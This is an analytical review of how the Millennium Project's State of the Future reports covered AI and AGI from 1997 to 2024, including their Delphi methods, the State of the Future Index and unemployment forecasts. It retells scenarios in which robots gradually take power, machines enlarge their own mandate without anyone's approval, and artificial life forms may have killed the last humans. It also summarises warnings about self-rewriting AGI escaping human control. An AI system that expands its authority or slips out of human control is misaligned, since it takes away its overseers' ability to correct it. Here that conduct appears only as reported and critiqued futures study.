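# Artificial intelligence and AGI in the Millennium Project's State of the Future reports, 1997 to 2024

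## What the State of the Future reports are and how they are made

*State of the Future* is a series of twenty reports on the prospects of humanity, published by the Millennium Project, a non-profit think tank in Washington, D.C. The first came out in 1997 and the latest in September 2024. Their subjects range from drinking water to organised crime. The early editions present artificial intelligence (AI) as one technology among many in long-range scenarios. By the mid-2010s, the reports describe it as a threat to jobs and possibly to human control. The 2024 edition has a full chapter on governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means, roughly, AI that can handle unfamiliar problems as well as people can.

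Jerome Glenn, who co-founded the project in 1996 and still runs it, is a named author of all twenty editions. Theodore Gordon co-wrote every edition through 2013–14. Gordon is not named on the title pages of the 2015–16 and 2017 editions, despite helping with the calculations for 2017, but is named again in 2024. Elizabeth Florescu, the project's director of research, has been a named author since 2008.

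The reports came out every year until 2012, followed by editions for 2013–14, 2015–16 and 2017. (The 2017 edition exists as versions 19.0 and 19.1, which differ only in their infographics.) The next edition appeared seven years later, in 2024. Chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public during that gap. From 2000, the printed book was usually a summary of about 100 pages, and the research behind it was on a CD that grew from 1,000 pages in 2000 to about 10,000 in 2012. The 2024 edition is a single electronic volume of about 500 pages.

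The Millennium Project grew out of a feasibility study in the early 1990s, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the UN Development Programme and UNESCO. By the project's count, over 200 futurists and scholars from about 50 countries took part. Futurists study possible futures, often to advise governments or companies. According to his Millennium Project biography, Glenn was the Washington representative of the United Nations University from 1988 to 2007. The American Council for the United Nations University published the reports until 2006. The project says it became an independent organisation in 2009.

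### How an edition comes together

The work starts with the Nodes, local groups of people and institutions that act for the project in their own country or region. There were 63 in 2017, and The Millennium Project now counts 72. As Glenn and Florescu (2017) explain in *State of the Future 19.1*, the Nodes pick the experts, translate the questionnaires, hold interviews and run workshops. Most people in the Nodes are volunteers.

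The experts then give their judgements, mainly through Delphi surveys. In a Delphi survey, the organisers put questions to a panel, collect the answers and the reasons for them, and show both to the whole panel, whose members may then revise their answers. The project's first studies did this in several rounds. Later ones mostly use a Real-Time Delphi, an online version without rounds, in which participants see the results as they form and can change their answers until the survey closes. *2030 State of the Future Index* (Di Berardo, 2022) announced one such survey on 7 January 2022, with a closing date of 20 February. The invitation went to futurists, scientists, policymakers and others, and anyone could take part by writing in.

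The staff combine survey answers with news items, earlier studies and readers' comments, and rewrite the standing chapters. For the 2017 edition, Glenn led this work, thirty interns did research, and about forty reviewers, including Gordon and Florescu, commented on drafts. The Millennium Project's *15 Global Challenges* lists more than 30 expert reviewers and over 50 interns for the latest texts, to which the Node chairs added regional material. The staff also used AI tools to refine the drafts. The Millennium Project (2024) reported nearly a thousand contributors to the whole edition.

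Much of the evidence behind the 2017 edition is now hard to check. Glenn and Florescu kept many of the references, and the data and equations for their index, in the online Global Futures Intelligence System. The Millennium Project's *15 Global Challenges History* says that technical problems after 2017 made the system impossible to repair and that it is no longer available. The printed edition's footnotes cover only part of that evidence.

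### What a Delphi survey can and cannot show

The usual objection to Delphi surveys begins with who answers. The Millennium Project's panels consist of people whom a Node has picked or who have answered a call, so unlike a pollster's random sample, they do not represent any larger population. A panel of futurists interested in AI does not represent AI researchers, or even futurists in general.

Agreement among participants is also hard to interpret. Participants who can see the group's answer tend to move towards it, and a panel that has converged may still be wrong. The project stresses that there is more consensus about the world's main problems, and about what to do, than the news media show. That may be true, but an organisation that finds its experts through its own network should expect them to agree more than outsiders would. Readers cannot tell from the surveys how much of the consensus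 comes from the choice of participants.

Those who use the method reply that their aim is to collect reasons from people who know a subject, on questions for which there are no data yet, and that a poll of a random sample of the public would not supply them. They consider revision a strength because participants can change their answers when they meet a better argument. Glenn and Florescu answer the criticism that the panels are narrow by saying that the Nodes ensure a diversity of opinions and global views. More than 4,500 people from over 75 countries have contributed since 1996.

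This seems a good defence of Delphi as a way of collecting arguments, but a much weaker defence of the numbers it produces. An average date or percentage describes the views of the panel. Having participants from many countries helps with regional questions such as water or migration, where a participant in Bolivia knows things that one in Finland does not. It probably helps less with AI, because futurists in both places may have read the same few books.

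### The fifteen Challenges and where AI fits

Since 1999 each edition has sorted its findings under fifteen standing questions, the 15 Global Challenges. These began as two lists. In 1996–97 the project asked an international panel for the most important issues facing humanity, using a literature review, interviews and several Delphi rounds. The panel produced 182 developments and 131 actions to address them, which the project condensed into 15 Global Issues for the first report. A year later it asked about opportunities in the same way, got 180 developments and 213 actions, and condensed them into 15 Global Opportunities. In 1998 the project's planning committee decided to merge the lists so that it could follow one set of items from year to year. The merged list also had fifteen items and 213 actions, which the project says was a coincidence.

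In short form, the Challenges are:

1. Sustainable development and climate change
2. Water and sanitation
3. Population and resources
4. Democratisation
5. Global foresight and decision-making
6. Information and communications technology
7. The gap between rich and poor
8. Health
9. Education and learning
10. Peace and conflict
11. The status of women
12. Transnational organised crime
13. Energy
14. Science and technology
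15. Global ethics

The order of the fifteen challenges is not a ranking, and none of them is devoted to AI, which falls mainly under Challenges 6 and 14. Glenn and Florescu's executive summary in *2015-16 State of the Future* mentions AI under Challenge 6 as something to make available to everyone, along with supercomputing power. Under Challenge 14, AI appears between 3D printing and robotics in a long list of technologies whose combined effects would speed up change. The question for Challenge 6 has since been reworded and now names artificial intelligence alongside big data and cloud computing.

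Challenge 6 is about how the technology can work for everyone, and Challenge 14 is about how breakthroughs can come faster. Neither naturally covers the idea that some kinds of AI should come slowly or not at all. Glenn and his co-authors raise that worry mostly in the executive summaries and in special chapters that vary from edition to edition. The 2017 edition has a set of scenarios on work and technology in 2050. The 2024 table of contents in The Millennium Project's *State of the Future version 20.0* lists seven parts, three of which concern AI: one on the transition to AGI, one on a hopeful picture of life with AGI in 2045, and one on robots in 2050. A reader can follow water through a quarter of a century by turning to Challenge 2 each time, but AI is spread over several places, so a short passage under Challenge 6 does not mean that Glenn and his co-authors had little to say about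 it that year.

### Narrow, general and super

The reports distinguish three kinds of AI, defined in the executive summary of the 2024 edition. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) has limited purposes, such as spotting cancer in a scan or driving a car. The project also classes generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request, as ANI. AGI would be able to learn, rewrite its own code and work through many kinds of new problems on its own initiative, about as well as people or better. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would choose its own goals, and people could not control it or understand what it was doing.

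Two of these definitions are unusual. The *State of the Future* classes a system as narrow even if it will answer a question on almost any subject. To count as general, the system would also have to act independently and extend its own abilities. Other writers mostly use ASI to mean a machine far more capable than any human being, whether or not anyone controls it. The *State of the Future* makes the loss of control part of the definition, so an immensely capable machine that still did as people told it would not count as ASI. By this definition, people could never govern ASI, only the systems that come before it.

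### The State of the Future Index

The project also summarizes its findings in one number, the State of the Future Index (SOFI). The index dates from 2000–01, when a Delphi panel chose indicators of progress on each Challenge and Gordon devised a way to combine them. It is meant to show whether the human condition in a country or region has improved and seems likely to keep improving, according to *Producing State of the Future Indexes Using the International Futures Model* (2024).

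Expert panels choose the indicators, their weights, and the best and worst plausible values for each in ten years. Staff then collect at least twenty years of data for each indicator, fit a curve to them with commercial software, and extend it into the future. Combining the weighted indicators gives a single index. The 2017 index rose by 3.14% a year from 1990 to 2017 and was projected to rise by 1.14% a year over the next decade. Glenn and Florescu attributed the slowdown mostly to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. They added that the number of terrorist attacks, which nobody can predict, had a large effect on the result.

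The index includes no measure of AI. The 2015 index had 28 variables and the 2017 index had 29, and in both the closest to AI is the number of internet users per hundred people. Both also include spending on research and development and the share of workers in high-skilled jobs. The Millennium Project's *State of the Future Index* lists all 29 variables in the 2024 edition, which still include internet use and research spending. That edition adds patent applications and drops high-skilled employment, perhaps the indicator most likely to reflect AI's effect on professional work. Glenn and Florescu mentioned in 2017 that somebody could build a separate index for artificial intelligence. The main index may lack an AI variable partly because of the rule about data, since few measures of AI went back twenty years.

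AI could therefore affect the index only indirectly, after it had already changed something like unemployment or national income. The COVID-19 pandemic is an example of such an indirect effect. The project calculated the index once with data from before the pandemic and once with later data, using the same variables, and the second outlook was visibly worse. No one could have predicted this from the earlier curves. The summary of the 2024 State of the Future report says that the human condition will be better in 2035 if the trends continue, but those trends contain almost no information about AI. The same summary calls unregulated AGI a possible route to an existential threat.

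The project acknowledges that gains in one area of the index can hide losses in another, and Glenn and Florescu warned in 2017 that "the apparent precision of an index should not be mistaken for accuracy." They described the curves as mathematical extrapolations and not professional forecasts, which is hard to reconcile with reporting a growth rate to two decimal places. For some indicators in the latest index, the fitted curve ends up better than the panel's average "best" value. The project concludes that the panel was more pessimistic than the data suggest, but the panel may have known of something not reflected in the past twenty years of data.

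### What reviewers have made of the series

Foresight specialists are divided on the reports. Loveridge (2012), in *State of the Future*, a review in the journal *Foresight*, called the series an enigma after fifteen years and admitted being closer to infuriated than admiring. Loveridge acknowledged that such reports are very hard to write because they must cover very different subjects with some authority throughout. That difficulty applies to AI, which is one of dozens of technical and other subjects covered by a small team of generalists. Marien, in *Two Cheers for the Millennium Project*, found the 2013–14 edition "awesome but unwieldy."

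The two friendlier reviews do not compare any forecast from an earlier edition with what happened afterwards. Calof and Smith (2018), in *State of the future V19 and the global futures system*, praised the range of methods behind the 2017 edition but thought the amount of material might intimidate newcomers. They opened with a page of endorsements from officials and executives, which they took as evidence of the report's impact. Halal (2013), in *2012 State of the Future*, was even more positive, but had taken part in the project since its founding and later reviewed drafts for the 2017 edition. Even Halal remarked on how much editorial work it would take to check so much material for accuracy.

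## Artificial intelligence in the scenarios of 1997 to 2012

Until 2012, Glenn, Gordon and their colleagues wrote about AI mostly in scenarios, invented accounts of how the future might unfold. The 2012 edition contains eight sets of scenarios, dating from 1998 to 2011. One, from 1999, describes the world the project would like to see in 2050. Others deal with terrorism, energy, peace in the Middle East and the future of Latin America. AI features prominently in two sets, one looking a thousand years ahead and the other about science and technology in 2025.

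In both, and in a 2006–07 survey on education, AI was mainly a means of extending human minds. The fear that machines might rule or replace people already appeared in 2000, but the project did not yet treat it as a problem for governments to solve.

### Scoring the next thousand years

The project ran its thousand-year study in 1999–2000 with the Foundation for the Future, which held seminars on humanity in the year 3000. The Millennium Project's *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012) contains the questionnaire and the results. The panel consisted of seminar participants and other experts, some of whom the Nodes had recommended. They scored 19 factors that might affect humanity over the next thousand years, each on three scales from 1 to 5:

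- how probable it was that the factor would influence the human condition
- how important its effect would be if it did
- how far policy or money could change its course

The staff then multiplied the three average scores, so results could range from 1 to 125. "Increasing intelligence", for example, averaged 3.667 for probability, 4.024 for importance and 3.548 for influence. The product, about 52.4, put it sixth.

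| Factor | Rank | Probability | Importance | Influence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-environment dynamics | 1 | 4.114 | 4.163 | 4.095 | 70.1 |
| Nanotechnology | 4 | 4.311 | 3.814 | 3.930 | 64.6 |
| Increasing intelligence | 6 | 3.667 | 4.024 | 3.548 | 52.4 |
| Control over forces able to destroy humanity | 8 | 2.891 | 4.341 | 3.788 | 47.5 |
| Conscious-technology | 9 | 3.545 | 3.548 | 3.738 | 47.0 |
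| Extraterrestrial contact | 17 | 2.359 | 3.876 | 2.811 | 25.7 |

The questionnaire listed nanotechnology as a separate factor but included AI only as part of conscious-technology, Glenn's term for a future in which people and intelligent machines merge. It defined conscious-technology as a combination of AI, nanotechnology, bionics, materials science, genetic engineering and telecommunications that produces a new kind of augmented human being. "Increasing intelligence" also referred to people, and their ability to deal with unexpected problems. Panellists who expected machines to become intelligent independently of people had no factor to score for this, though they could suggest one.

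At least one panellist did expect that. In an anonymous comment on whether the exercise made sense, the panellist wrote that "synthetic intelligence of human levels" would arrive within a few decades and quickly pass the human level by several orders of magnitude. The comment compared people trying to forecast beyond that point to blue-green algae trying to predict the future of apes.

The ranking deserves little weight. Multiplying the scores treats "almost certain" (4) as exactly twice "maybe" (2), and nothing in the wording of the scale supports that. It also lowers the rank of achievements that the panel thought unlikely. Control over the forces that could destroy humanity had the second-highest importance score, but it fell to eighth place because the panel doubted that people would ever gain such control. In a study meant to draw attention to threats to long-term survival, that doubt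 seems a reason to move the factor up the list. On importance alone, conscious-technology would have come thirteenth, behind contact with extraterrestrials. The ranking also mislabels the factor in fifth place as "Forms of Movement". The questionnaire has it as forms of governance, and the mistake was still there in the 2012 edition.

### Free, enslaved or eliminated

The staff worked the panel's comments into six scenarios for the year 3000. Glenn was the main author of three and Gordon of the other three. Eight questions came up as they reviewed the drafts, including whether AI would free people to evolve their minds, enslave them or eliminate them. Each outcome has its own scenario.

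AI helps to free people in Glenn's "Still Alive at 3000". Ten billion people live on Earth and 50 billion in space, supported by a combination of AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology. People have improved human, artificial and network intelligence together, and have kept adding rules that force wisdom and ethics into every system. Each person is in such constant contact with other people and with AIs that nobody can measure individual intelligence any more. Wars, natural disasters and new diseases have brought humanity close to extinction several times, but the AI never turns against anyone. Glenn doesn't explain how anyone would write wisdom into a machine, or who would decide what counted as wise.

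Gordon's "The Rise and Fall of the Robot Empire" is closer to later worries about AI. Robots begin as crude machines for dull, dangerous and repetitive work. They improve after an international project maps the connections in the human brain, which gives AI a firmer basis. By 2200 there are about 100 million robots, which can repair and copy themselves and generally follow a set of Laws of Robotics. In 2235 most of them join a shared wireless network, through which they share everything they know. Their users favour this because it makes every robot cleverer at little cost. Robots become teachers, politicians and artists, and they regard people with tolerance and some pity. When resources run short, most go to the robots because the robots make the best use of them.

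In Gordon's story, people lose power without anyone deciding to hand it over, through a series of choices that each made sense to those using the machines at the time. This is a subtler account of how people might lose control than a robot uprising.

The recovery is much less convincing. From about 2500, "cyber commandos" led by hereditary general-priests study the robots' weaknesses, and over three generations they carry out a plan to stop the machines from copying themselves. Gordon acknowledges that the robots are in many ways cleverer than the people plotting against them, but writes that human ingenuity, secrecy and distraction, among other things, were enough: "It took awhile but it worked." He does not explain how the commandos kept a secret for three generations from machines that were everywhere and shared all they learned.

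By 3000 in Gordon's scenario, the robots are back under human control, but few pure robots and hardly any pure humans are left. Nearly everyone is a cyborg, with manufactured parts and altered genes. Glenn's scenario ends in roughly the same way, with people who have absorbed the technology, but the change is gradual and mostly cooperative rather than the result of centuries of subordination.

Glenn also wrote the scenario in which humanity dies out, "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix". War, disease and escaped nanotechnology wreck civilisation, and groups in the safer regions create artificial life forms to run energy, food, water and telecommunications. These restore some order, but humanity is gone by the twenty-fourth century. People have mostly destroyed themselves, though Glenn raises the possibility that the artificial life forms judged the last of them a threat and killed them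 "before they knew what hit them".

Glenn's "The Great Divides" combines all the outcomes. Some people reject advanced technology and stay on Earth. Others merge with it and become "con-techs", short for conscious-technology beings, most of whom have left the planet. The con-techs then create artificial life forms. An early one hunts down biological and nanotechnological weapons left behind by terrorists. Its success encourages further research, and by 3000 no human of either kind can understand the variety of artificial life, let alone control it. People believe these beings help keep the peace between the two human groups. They would probably count as artificial superintelligence by the definition in the 2024 edition, but Glenn presents them here without much alarm.

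Some panellists sent in their own scenarios. Rosaleen Love imagined trade talks in Seattle in 2050 where robot economists do the negotiating. The robots start out with the three laws from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, under which a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders and must protect itself. As they gain experience, the police robots outside the talks extend the first law to cover harm to robots, and the economists read the part about preventing harm as authority to raise living standards in developing countries. Love treats this as moral growth, but the machines are also enlarging their own mandate, apparently without approval from anyone in the story.

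### Science and technology in 2025

The scenarios for 2025 are more useful for checking the project's expectations because that year has passed. The project wrote them in 2003, after three years of studies on how to manage science and technology. All four appear in *Science and Technology 2025 Global Scenarios* (The Millennium Project, 2012).

The scenario with the most to do with AI is "S&T Develops a Mind of Its Own" (S&T is science and technology). In its version of 2025, people wear CyberNow, clothing and glasses that keep them permanently online and monitor their health. Nearly 70% of the world is connected to the network behind it, and 44% wear some form of CyberNow at least once a week. Employers, insurers and governments often give the equipment away. Software adapts lessons to each pupil, looks for signs that a child may become violent, and automatically reports those signs to the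 authorities. Personal software agents that act on a user's behalf are built into so many systems that people can no longer tell who is giving instructions and who is answering questions.

The project also invented an institution for this world, the International Science and Technology Organization (ISTO). It starts as a shared information system with a small staff. National academies, universities, companies and professional groups each update their own part of its data, and ISTO's staff make the whole easy to search. Companies cooperate because the data help them find partners and markets. ISTO makes dangerous research visible but cannot forbid anything. Scientists who break the rules find it harder to get funded, hired or published.

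ISTO then becomes a regulator, though no one planned it. Science moves so fast that each new law is out of date by the time it takes effect, and researchers can take work banned in one country to another. Governments rely so heavily on ISTO's information that ISTO sets priorities by default. ISTO comes to depend on exchanges among computer systems, which give early warning of disasters, manage repairs and prompt governments to do their duty. At this point the project asks whether humans or technology were really in charge.

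The question remains open. Some people in the scenario fear that pure computer intelligence will surpass both humans and human-computer combinations. The project compares the technology to children who grow up and look after their ageing parents, then offers a conscious-technology future of "peace and plenty" as an alternative. As in Gordon's robot story, people gradually lose control because relying on the machines is convenient.

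AI has a smaller and mostly helpful part in the other three scenarios:

- In "The World Wakes Up", a lone terrorist kills 25 million people with an engineered virus in 2021. ISTO gains real regulatory power, backed by the UN Security Council, and intelligent software helps to coordinate surveillance and education in order to catch the next attacker.
- In "Please Turn Off the Spigot", a corrupt commission supervises science. The reformers give its successor an "incorruptible" AI program that looks for self-dealing and helps to allocate research money.
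- In "Backlash", scientists first win the right to regulate themselves and then lose it to a global commission, which stifles research. AI teams build computers that supposedly reason better than people, but this takes up one sentence.

These three scenarios do not include AI in the research they treat as dangerous. In "The World Wakes Up", the Security Council has by 2025 authorised action to stop certain research on viruses, nanoweapons and particle physics. In "Backlash", the campaigners for regulation worry about self-replicating nanotechnology, engineered diseases, cloning and mind control. The project was writing in detail about international control of dangerous science in 2003, but it thought of AI mainly as a tool for the people exercising that control.

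### How the scenarios compare with the real 2025

The dates and percentages the project attached to these four scenarios show what it found plausible at the time. Scenarios are not forecasts, and these four could not all have come true because they contradict one another.

The scenario put widespread use of wearable computing much too early. It has 44% of the world wearing such devices every week, but in a later text on education, The Millennium Project describes smart contact lenses and augmented-reality glasses as products that several companies are testing. The scenario also has space elevators and five solar power satellites operating by 2025, and neither exists.

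By contrast, the scenario underestimates progress in AI. Its scientists in 2025 claim only that their work will make "real artificial intelligence" possible, and they hope to achieve it by reverse-engineering the brain. In the real 2025, generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek were improving and spreading rapidly, as the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* describes. These systems had learned mostly from enormous quantities of text, and their makers did not need a working model of the brain. Gordon's robots also owed their intelligence to a map of the brain, so the project seems to have consistently assumed that AI would depend on neuroscience. This may explain why it tied AI so closely to enhancing human minds, because if both depended on neuroscience, they would presumably arrive together.

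The project also misjudged who would do the work. The scenario has a vast cooperative programme, the Brain Trans-science Service, with money from the United States, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and a united Korea. Its corporate partners include IBM, Sony and Nestlé. In reality, developers competed to make their own systems the most prominent, and no one set up an ISTO, either as a library or as a regulator.

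The idea that people could be confused about who is instructing whom has held up better. People now delegate tasks to software agents, and the project recognized in 2003 that this could change who makes decisions, even if nobody intended it.

### Education in 2030

The project's next substantial look at AI came from a survey about education. South Korea's education ministry wanted ideas for a national vision of 2030, and the results had their own chapter in the 2007 edition. The Millennium Project's *Education and Learning Possibilities by the Year 2030* summarises the study, a Real-Time Delphi in which 213 people estimated how likely each of 19 possibilities was by 2030. The number of answers per question ranged from about 100 to about 181.

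Portable AI devices were among the possibilities the panel rated. They are on neither the list rated above 70% nor the list rated below 40%, so their average estimate must have been between 40% and 70%. The panel disagreed most about possibilities in this range. The panel gave more than 70% to "chemistry for brain enhancement" and to "Web 17.0", a far more advanced version of the web, and less than 40% to genetically increased intelligence and to microbes that make people cleverer.

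The panel thought drugs that improve the brain were more likely than AI that people could carry around. With four years to go, the AI estimate already looks too low, since anyone with a smartphone can use a chatbot. The estimate for brain-enhancing drugs is harder to judge, because its wording could cover drugs that already existed in 2007.

Some of the comments were more informative than the numbers. One was that instant information would let everyone look like an expert, making real expertise hard to find. Another was that portable AI might start a race to build "anti-artificial intelligence devices" for people who wanted to protect themselves as individuals. Participants also worried that only the rich would benefit. None of the comments in the published summary mentions students having a machine do their work for them. The survey was about making people more intelligent, and participants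 seem to have assumed that an intelligent device would do this for its owner.

### No "AGI" before 2013

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" does not occur in any of the six scenarios for the year 3000 or the four for 2025, or in the summary of the education survey. AI researchers had been using the term since the early 2000s, and the comment about blue-green algae makes clear that the idea was available too. As far as these studies show, the project did not distinguish between kinds of AI before 2013. "Artificial intelligence" could mean a program that checks research grants or a civilisation of robots, and readers had to work out from the story which was meant.

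Conscious-technology outlasted most of the scenarios' inventions. In the executive summary of the 2012 edition, The Millennium Project described humanity, its buildings and its computers as "becoming a continuum of consciousness and technology". It also compared computer systems, which were making more and more of civilisation's everyday decisions, to the autonomic nervous system, which runs the body without conscious thought. Glenn had used the same comparison in "Still Alive at 3000", but for old institutions such as nation-states and corporations. The 2012 summary's passages on information technology and on science mention 3D printers, synthetic biology and swarms of tiny robots, but not AI.

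## Jobs and loss of human control in the editions of 2013 to 2017

Between 2013 and 2017, Glenn and his co-authors began to treat AI as a present problem. They worried about jobs first. The fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines first appeared in the executive summary in 2015. Before then, it had appeared mostly in stories about the year 3000.

The 2013–14 edition has no chapter on AI. The contents list in The Millennium Project's *2013-14 State of the Future* includes special chapters on unhealthy food, coastal cities and terrorists who act alone. AI comes up mainly as a cause of job losses. In *Our Global Situation and Prospects for the Future*, an article adapted from the edition, Glenn asks how many drivers, factory workers and telephone support staff will lose their jobs to machines, but gives no estimates. Automation was spreading faster and more widely than in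 the industrial revolution, according to an executive summary passage reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *The state of the future* (2014). Companies needed fewer employees for each dollar of revenue, so economies could grow without adding jobs. Glenn proposed that people should sell their skills online to the whole world instead of looking for an employer nearby.

Glenn was more hopeful about "artificial brains", which Google was developing as personal assistants, but he cautioned that the financial experts behind the 2008 crisis already had data and software to make them smarter and still made selfish, short-term decisions. This is a good objection to the project's long-standing hope that technology would make people wiser, and Glenn did not answer it. The article does not mention machines escaping human control.

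Marien thought the edition was mostly uncritical of new technology. Since the edition acknowledged that robots were replacing workers, Marien asked why the fifteen Challenges did not include decent employment for all, which they still do not include.

### Hope and fear in 2015–16

In the next executive summary, Glenn and Florescu noted that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were warning that AI might grow beyond human control. They added that AI and other new technologies could cause massive unemployment whether or not AI turned into a science-fiction nightmare.

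They expected this mainly because of software that rewrites itself. Such a program would use feedback from sensors around the world to change its own code, then run the new version everywhere at once. They called this a unique factor in the history of job losses, because the machine would keep getting better at the work without a programmer's help. It would also be hard to control, because its code would keep changing after testing.

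In the slides for the Washington launch, Glenn and Florescu describe the danger more bluntly, putting AGI that evolves destructively beyond human control third in a list of twelve threats that also includes an asteroid impact. The term "artificial general intelligence" appears only once in the executive summary, in an aside about who might design new forms of life.

The same summary presents AI as a possible rescuer. Glenn and Florescu suggested that if leaders did not make decisions on the scale the world needed, AI might have to manage things for them, as the autonomic nervous system manages the body. The project had used this comparison in 2012 for what computers were already doing, but here it described a fallback in case politicians failed. Glenn and Florescu added that people would have to start work immediately on the conditions that would keep such an AI under control. That work would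 require foresight from leaders, and the fallback would be needed only if they lacked it.

The hopes and fears in this edition are consistent because both depend on what people do early on. If economic systems stay as they are, technology causes mass unemployment. If they change, people may enter a "self-actualization economy", in which they work at what interests them because they no longer have to work to survive. Glenn and Florescu wanted governments to consider a guaranteed basic income straight away, because introducing one might take a generation or two. In The Millennium Project's *The Nature of Work will Change or the World Faces Massive Unemployment* (2015), Glenn insisted that disaster was "not inevitable" and that AI and robots could release extraordinary creativity. Making the warning conditional is a reasonable way to encourage action, but it also makes the warning hard to prove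 wrong, because if mass unemployment never comes, the project can say that people changed course in time.

### Machine intelligence enters Challenge 6

In 2015–16, Challenge 6 asked how "the global convergence of information and communications technologies" could work for everyone. In 2017, Glenn and Florescu dropped "convergence" and asked the same of these technologies "along with machine intelligence, big data, and cloud computing". The text below the question still described a race to give everyone access to AI, and added coverage of investment in AI companies (about $15 billion across 2,250 deals from 2012 to 2016) and China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

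The text also distinguishes narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, much as the 2024 edition does. Only narrow AI existed in 2017. Glenn and Florescu wrote that AGI "might not be possible", though some people expected it by 2030, and called superintelligence "what science fiction warns about". They thought narrow AI was already eliminating some jobs, but AGI would have much larger effects on employment and culture. They also asked how testing and certification could keep up once people no longer fully understood how a system worked.

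The 2017 proposals for dealing with AI are scattered among the Challenges:

- **Challenge 6:** explore what a global agreement on the development and use of AI might contain.
- **Challenge 7:** tax new technologies, and work out whether countries could afford a basic income.
- **Challenge 14:** support research to prevent superintelligence from evolving against human interests.
- **Challenge 15:** create audits that expose the ethical assumptions in algorithms.

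The audits are the most practical of these, because they apply to systems that were already making decisions in 2017. The proposal for a global agreement is very tentative, and the one on superintelligence is a single line in a list that also includes clearing space debris. Glenn and Florescu did not say who should carry out either proposal or what the research would involve.

The executive summary of The Millennium Project's *State of the Future 19.0* gives the danger more prominence. Its second paragraph describes AI and quantum computing speeding up each other's development until people can neither control nor understand the result. The paragraph before it describes a world in which most people are "augmented geniuses". A chapter based on a NATO workshop raises a more immediate concern about control. It recommends redesigning counterterrorism systems that use AI, robots and networked sensors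 so that these systems do not become a greater threat to civilisation than the terrorists.

### Asking experts about unemployment

The project's largest effort on AI in these years was a study of work and technology in 2050. It began with a Real-Time Delphi, whose first results appeared in the 2015–16 edition. According to Glenn and Florescu, about 300 people answered. Far more described themselves as futurists (153) than as economists (39) or specialists in AI or related computing (27), though participants could give more than one occupation.

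The main question, reproduced in *Unemployment Rates to 2050*, was what percentage of the world could be unemployed in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050 if social, political and economic systems stayed the same and technology continued to accelerate. Future Skills Centre's *2050* reports that the 279 answers averaged 11% for 2020 and 24% for 2050, up from about 6% at the time of the survey. Some participants expected 50% or even almost total unemployment by 2050.

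The 24% average assumes that economic systems will not change for 35 years, which few people would expect, so it is not a forecast of unemployment in 2050. The figure also grew as it was repeated. A launch slide calls unemployment of 25–50% the "business-as-usual forecast", although the average was just below that range. In *2050*, their report on the survey for a German foundation, Daheim and Wintermann write in a heading that unemployment could increase *by* 24% or more. A 24% increase on a rate of 6% would give only about 7.4%.

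The panel's answer for 2020 is a fairer test, since economic systems changed little in five years, and it was wrong. The International Labour Organization estimates that world unemployment was between 6% and 7% in 2020, even though the pandemic had closed many workplaces, and about 5% by 2024. The State of the Future Index in the same edition, which extended past trends, gave a much better forecast of 6.2% in 2025. The launch slides do not explain why the panel expected a sharp rise when the index showed almost none.

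This error is weak evidence about 2050. The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of what the project feared, because people in poor countries often cannot afford to be unemployed and take whatever informal work they can find. But the panel clearly expected the damage to start much sooner than it did.

Survey respondents agreed less on remedies. A launch slide shows 182 ratings of guaranteed income. Respondents rated it absolutely necessary or very important by 2050 in 107 of them, irrelevant in 27 and not too necessary in 12. Glenn and Florescu acknowledged that no proposed action had reached a high level of consensus, and that nobody had produced plausible calculations of how countries would pay for a basic income.

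### Is it different this time?

The main objection to these fears is that people have predicted mass unemployment from machines before, and technology has so far created at least as many jobs as it has removed. When machines make a product cheaper, buyers can spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs supplying those things. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (2013), an American think tank, dismissed the fears as a new Luddism, after the English workers who smashed textile machines. It wanted policymakers to pursue higher productivity and more machines at every opportunity.

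Outside the project, Pew Research Center's *Key Findings* describes a survey of experts who build or write about technology. They largely agreed on how AI would develop but disagreed deeply about its effect on jobs over the next decade. The optimists cited the historical record and expected people to invent entirely new kinds of work. Like the Millennium Project's panels, the respondents were not a random sample, so the survey shows that informed people disagreed but not which side had more support.

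Glenn and Florescu accepted the history, but in 2017 they replied that the speed, scope and combined effects of the new technologies "may make it different this time". In 2015 they had also mentioned population growth, which is a weak argument because a larger population includes more customers as well as more workers. Speed is a better argument, because if jobs disappear faster than people can retrain, many could be out of work for years even if enough new jobs eventually appear.

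Even so, speed only explains why the transition might be painful. The argument about software that improves itself is the stronger reply. In the past, new jobs went to people because machines could not do them. If a machine could learn any new job faster than a person, that history would no longer be very reassuring. But this argument depends on AGI, which the 2017 edition says might not be possible. Glenn and Florescu would have made a clearer case if they had separated the claim that narrow AI may cause a difficult transition from the claim that AGI may leave people with little paid work to move to.

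### Three versions of 2050

The survey was the first of four Real-Time Delphis, which together drew on more than 450 futurists and other experts from over 45 countries. Glenn used the results to write three scenarios for 2050, and the other three Delphis collected judgements on them. Glenn and Florescu published the scenarios in 2017. In each of them the world has a workforce of six billion, divided as follows (in billions):

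| Scenario | Employed | Self-employed | Informal economy | Unemployed or in transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's Complicated – A Mixed Bag | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Political/Economic Turmoil – Future Despair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| If Humans Were Free – The Self-Actualization Economy | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In "It's Complicated", AGI appears in the 2030s, after a "Great Brain Race" among American, European and Chinese research projects. The AGI rewrites its own code and by the mid-2030s can learn almost anything much faster than people can. Retraining programmes cannot keep up, unemployment rises again, and governments turn to guaranteed incomes. Trade unions limit the damage by campaigning for machines that help workers rather than replace them. Automation also slows itself somewhat, because people without incomes cannot buy what the machines make. Around 2040, some AI characters in computer games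 develop goals of their own and cause several disasters, which volunteer hackers eventually contain. ISTO returns as an online information system.

The narrator of this scenario says the old fears of mass unemployment were unfounded, yet a billion people out of six billion, or about 17%, are unemployed or in transition. That is nearly three times the rate when the panel answered the survey. The narrator also reasons that technology must have created at least as many jobs as it destroyed, because four billion people now have work, compared with three billion early in the century. This does not follow, because the population has also grown.

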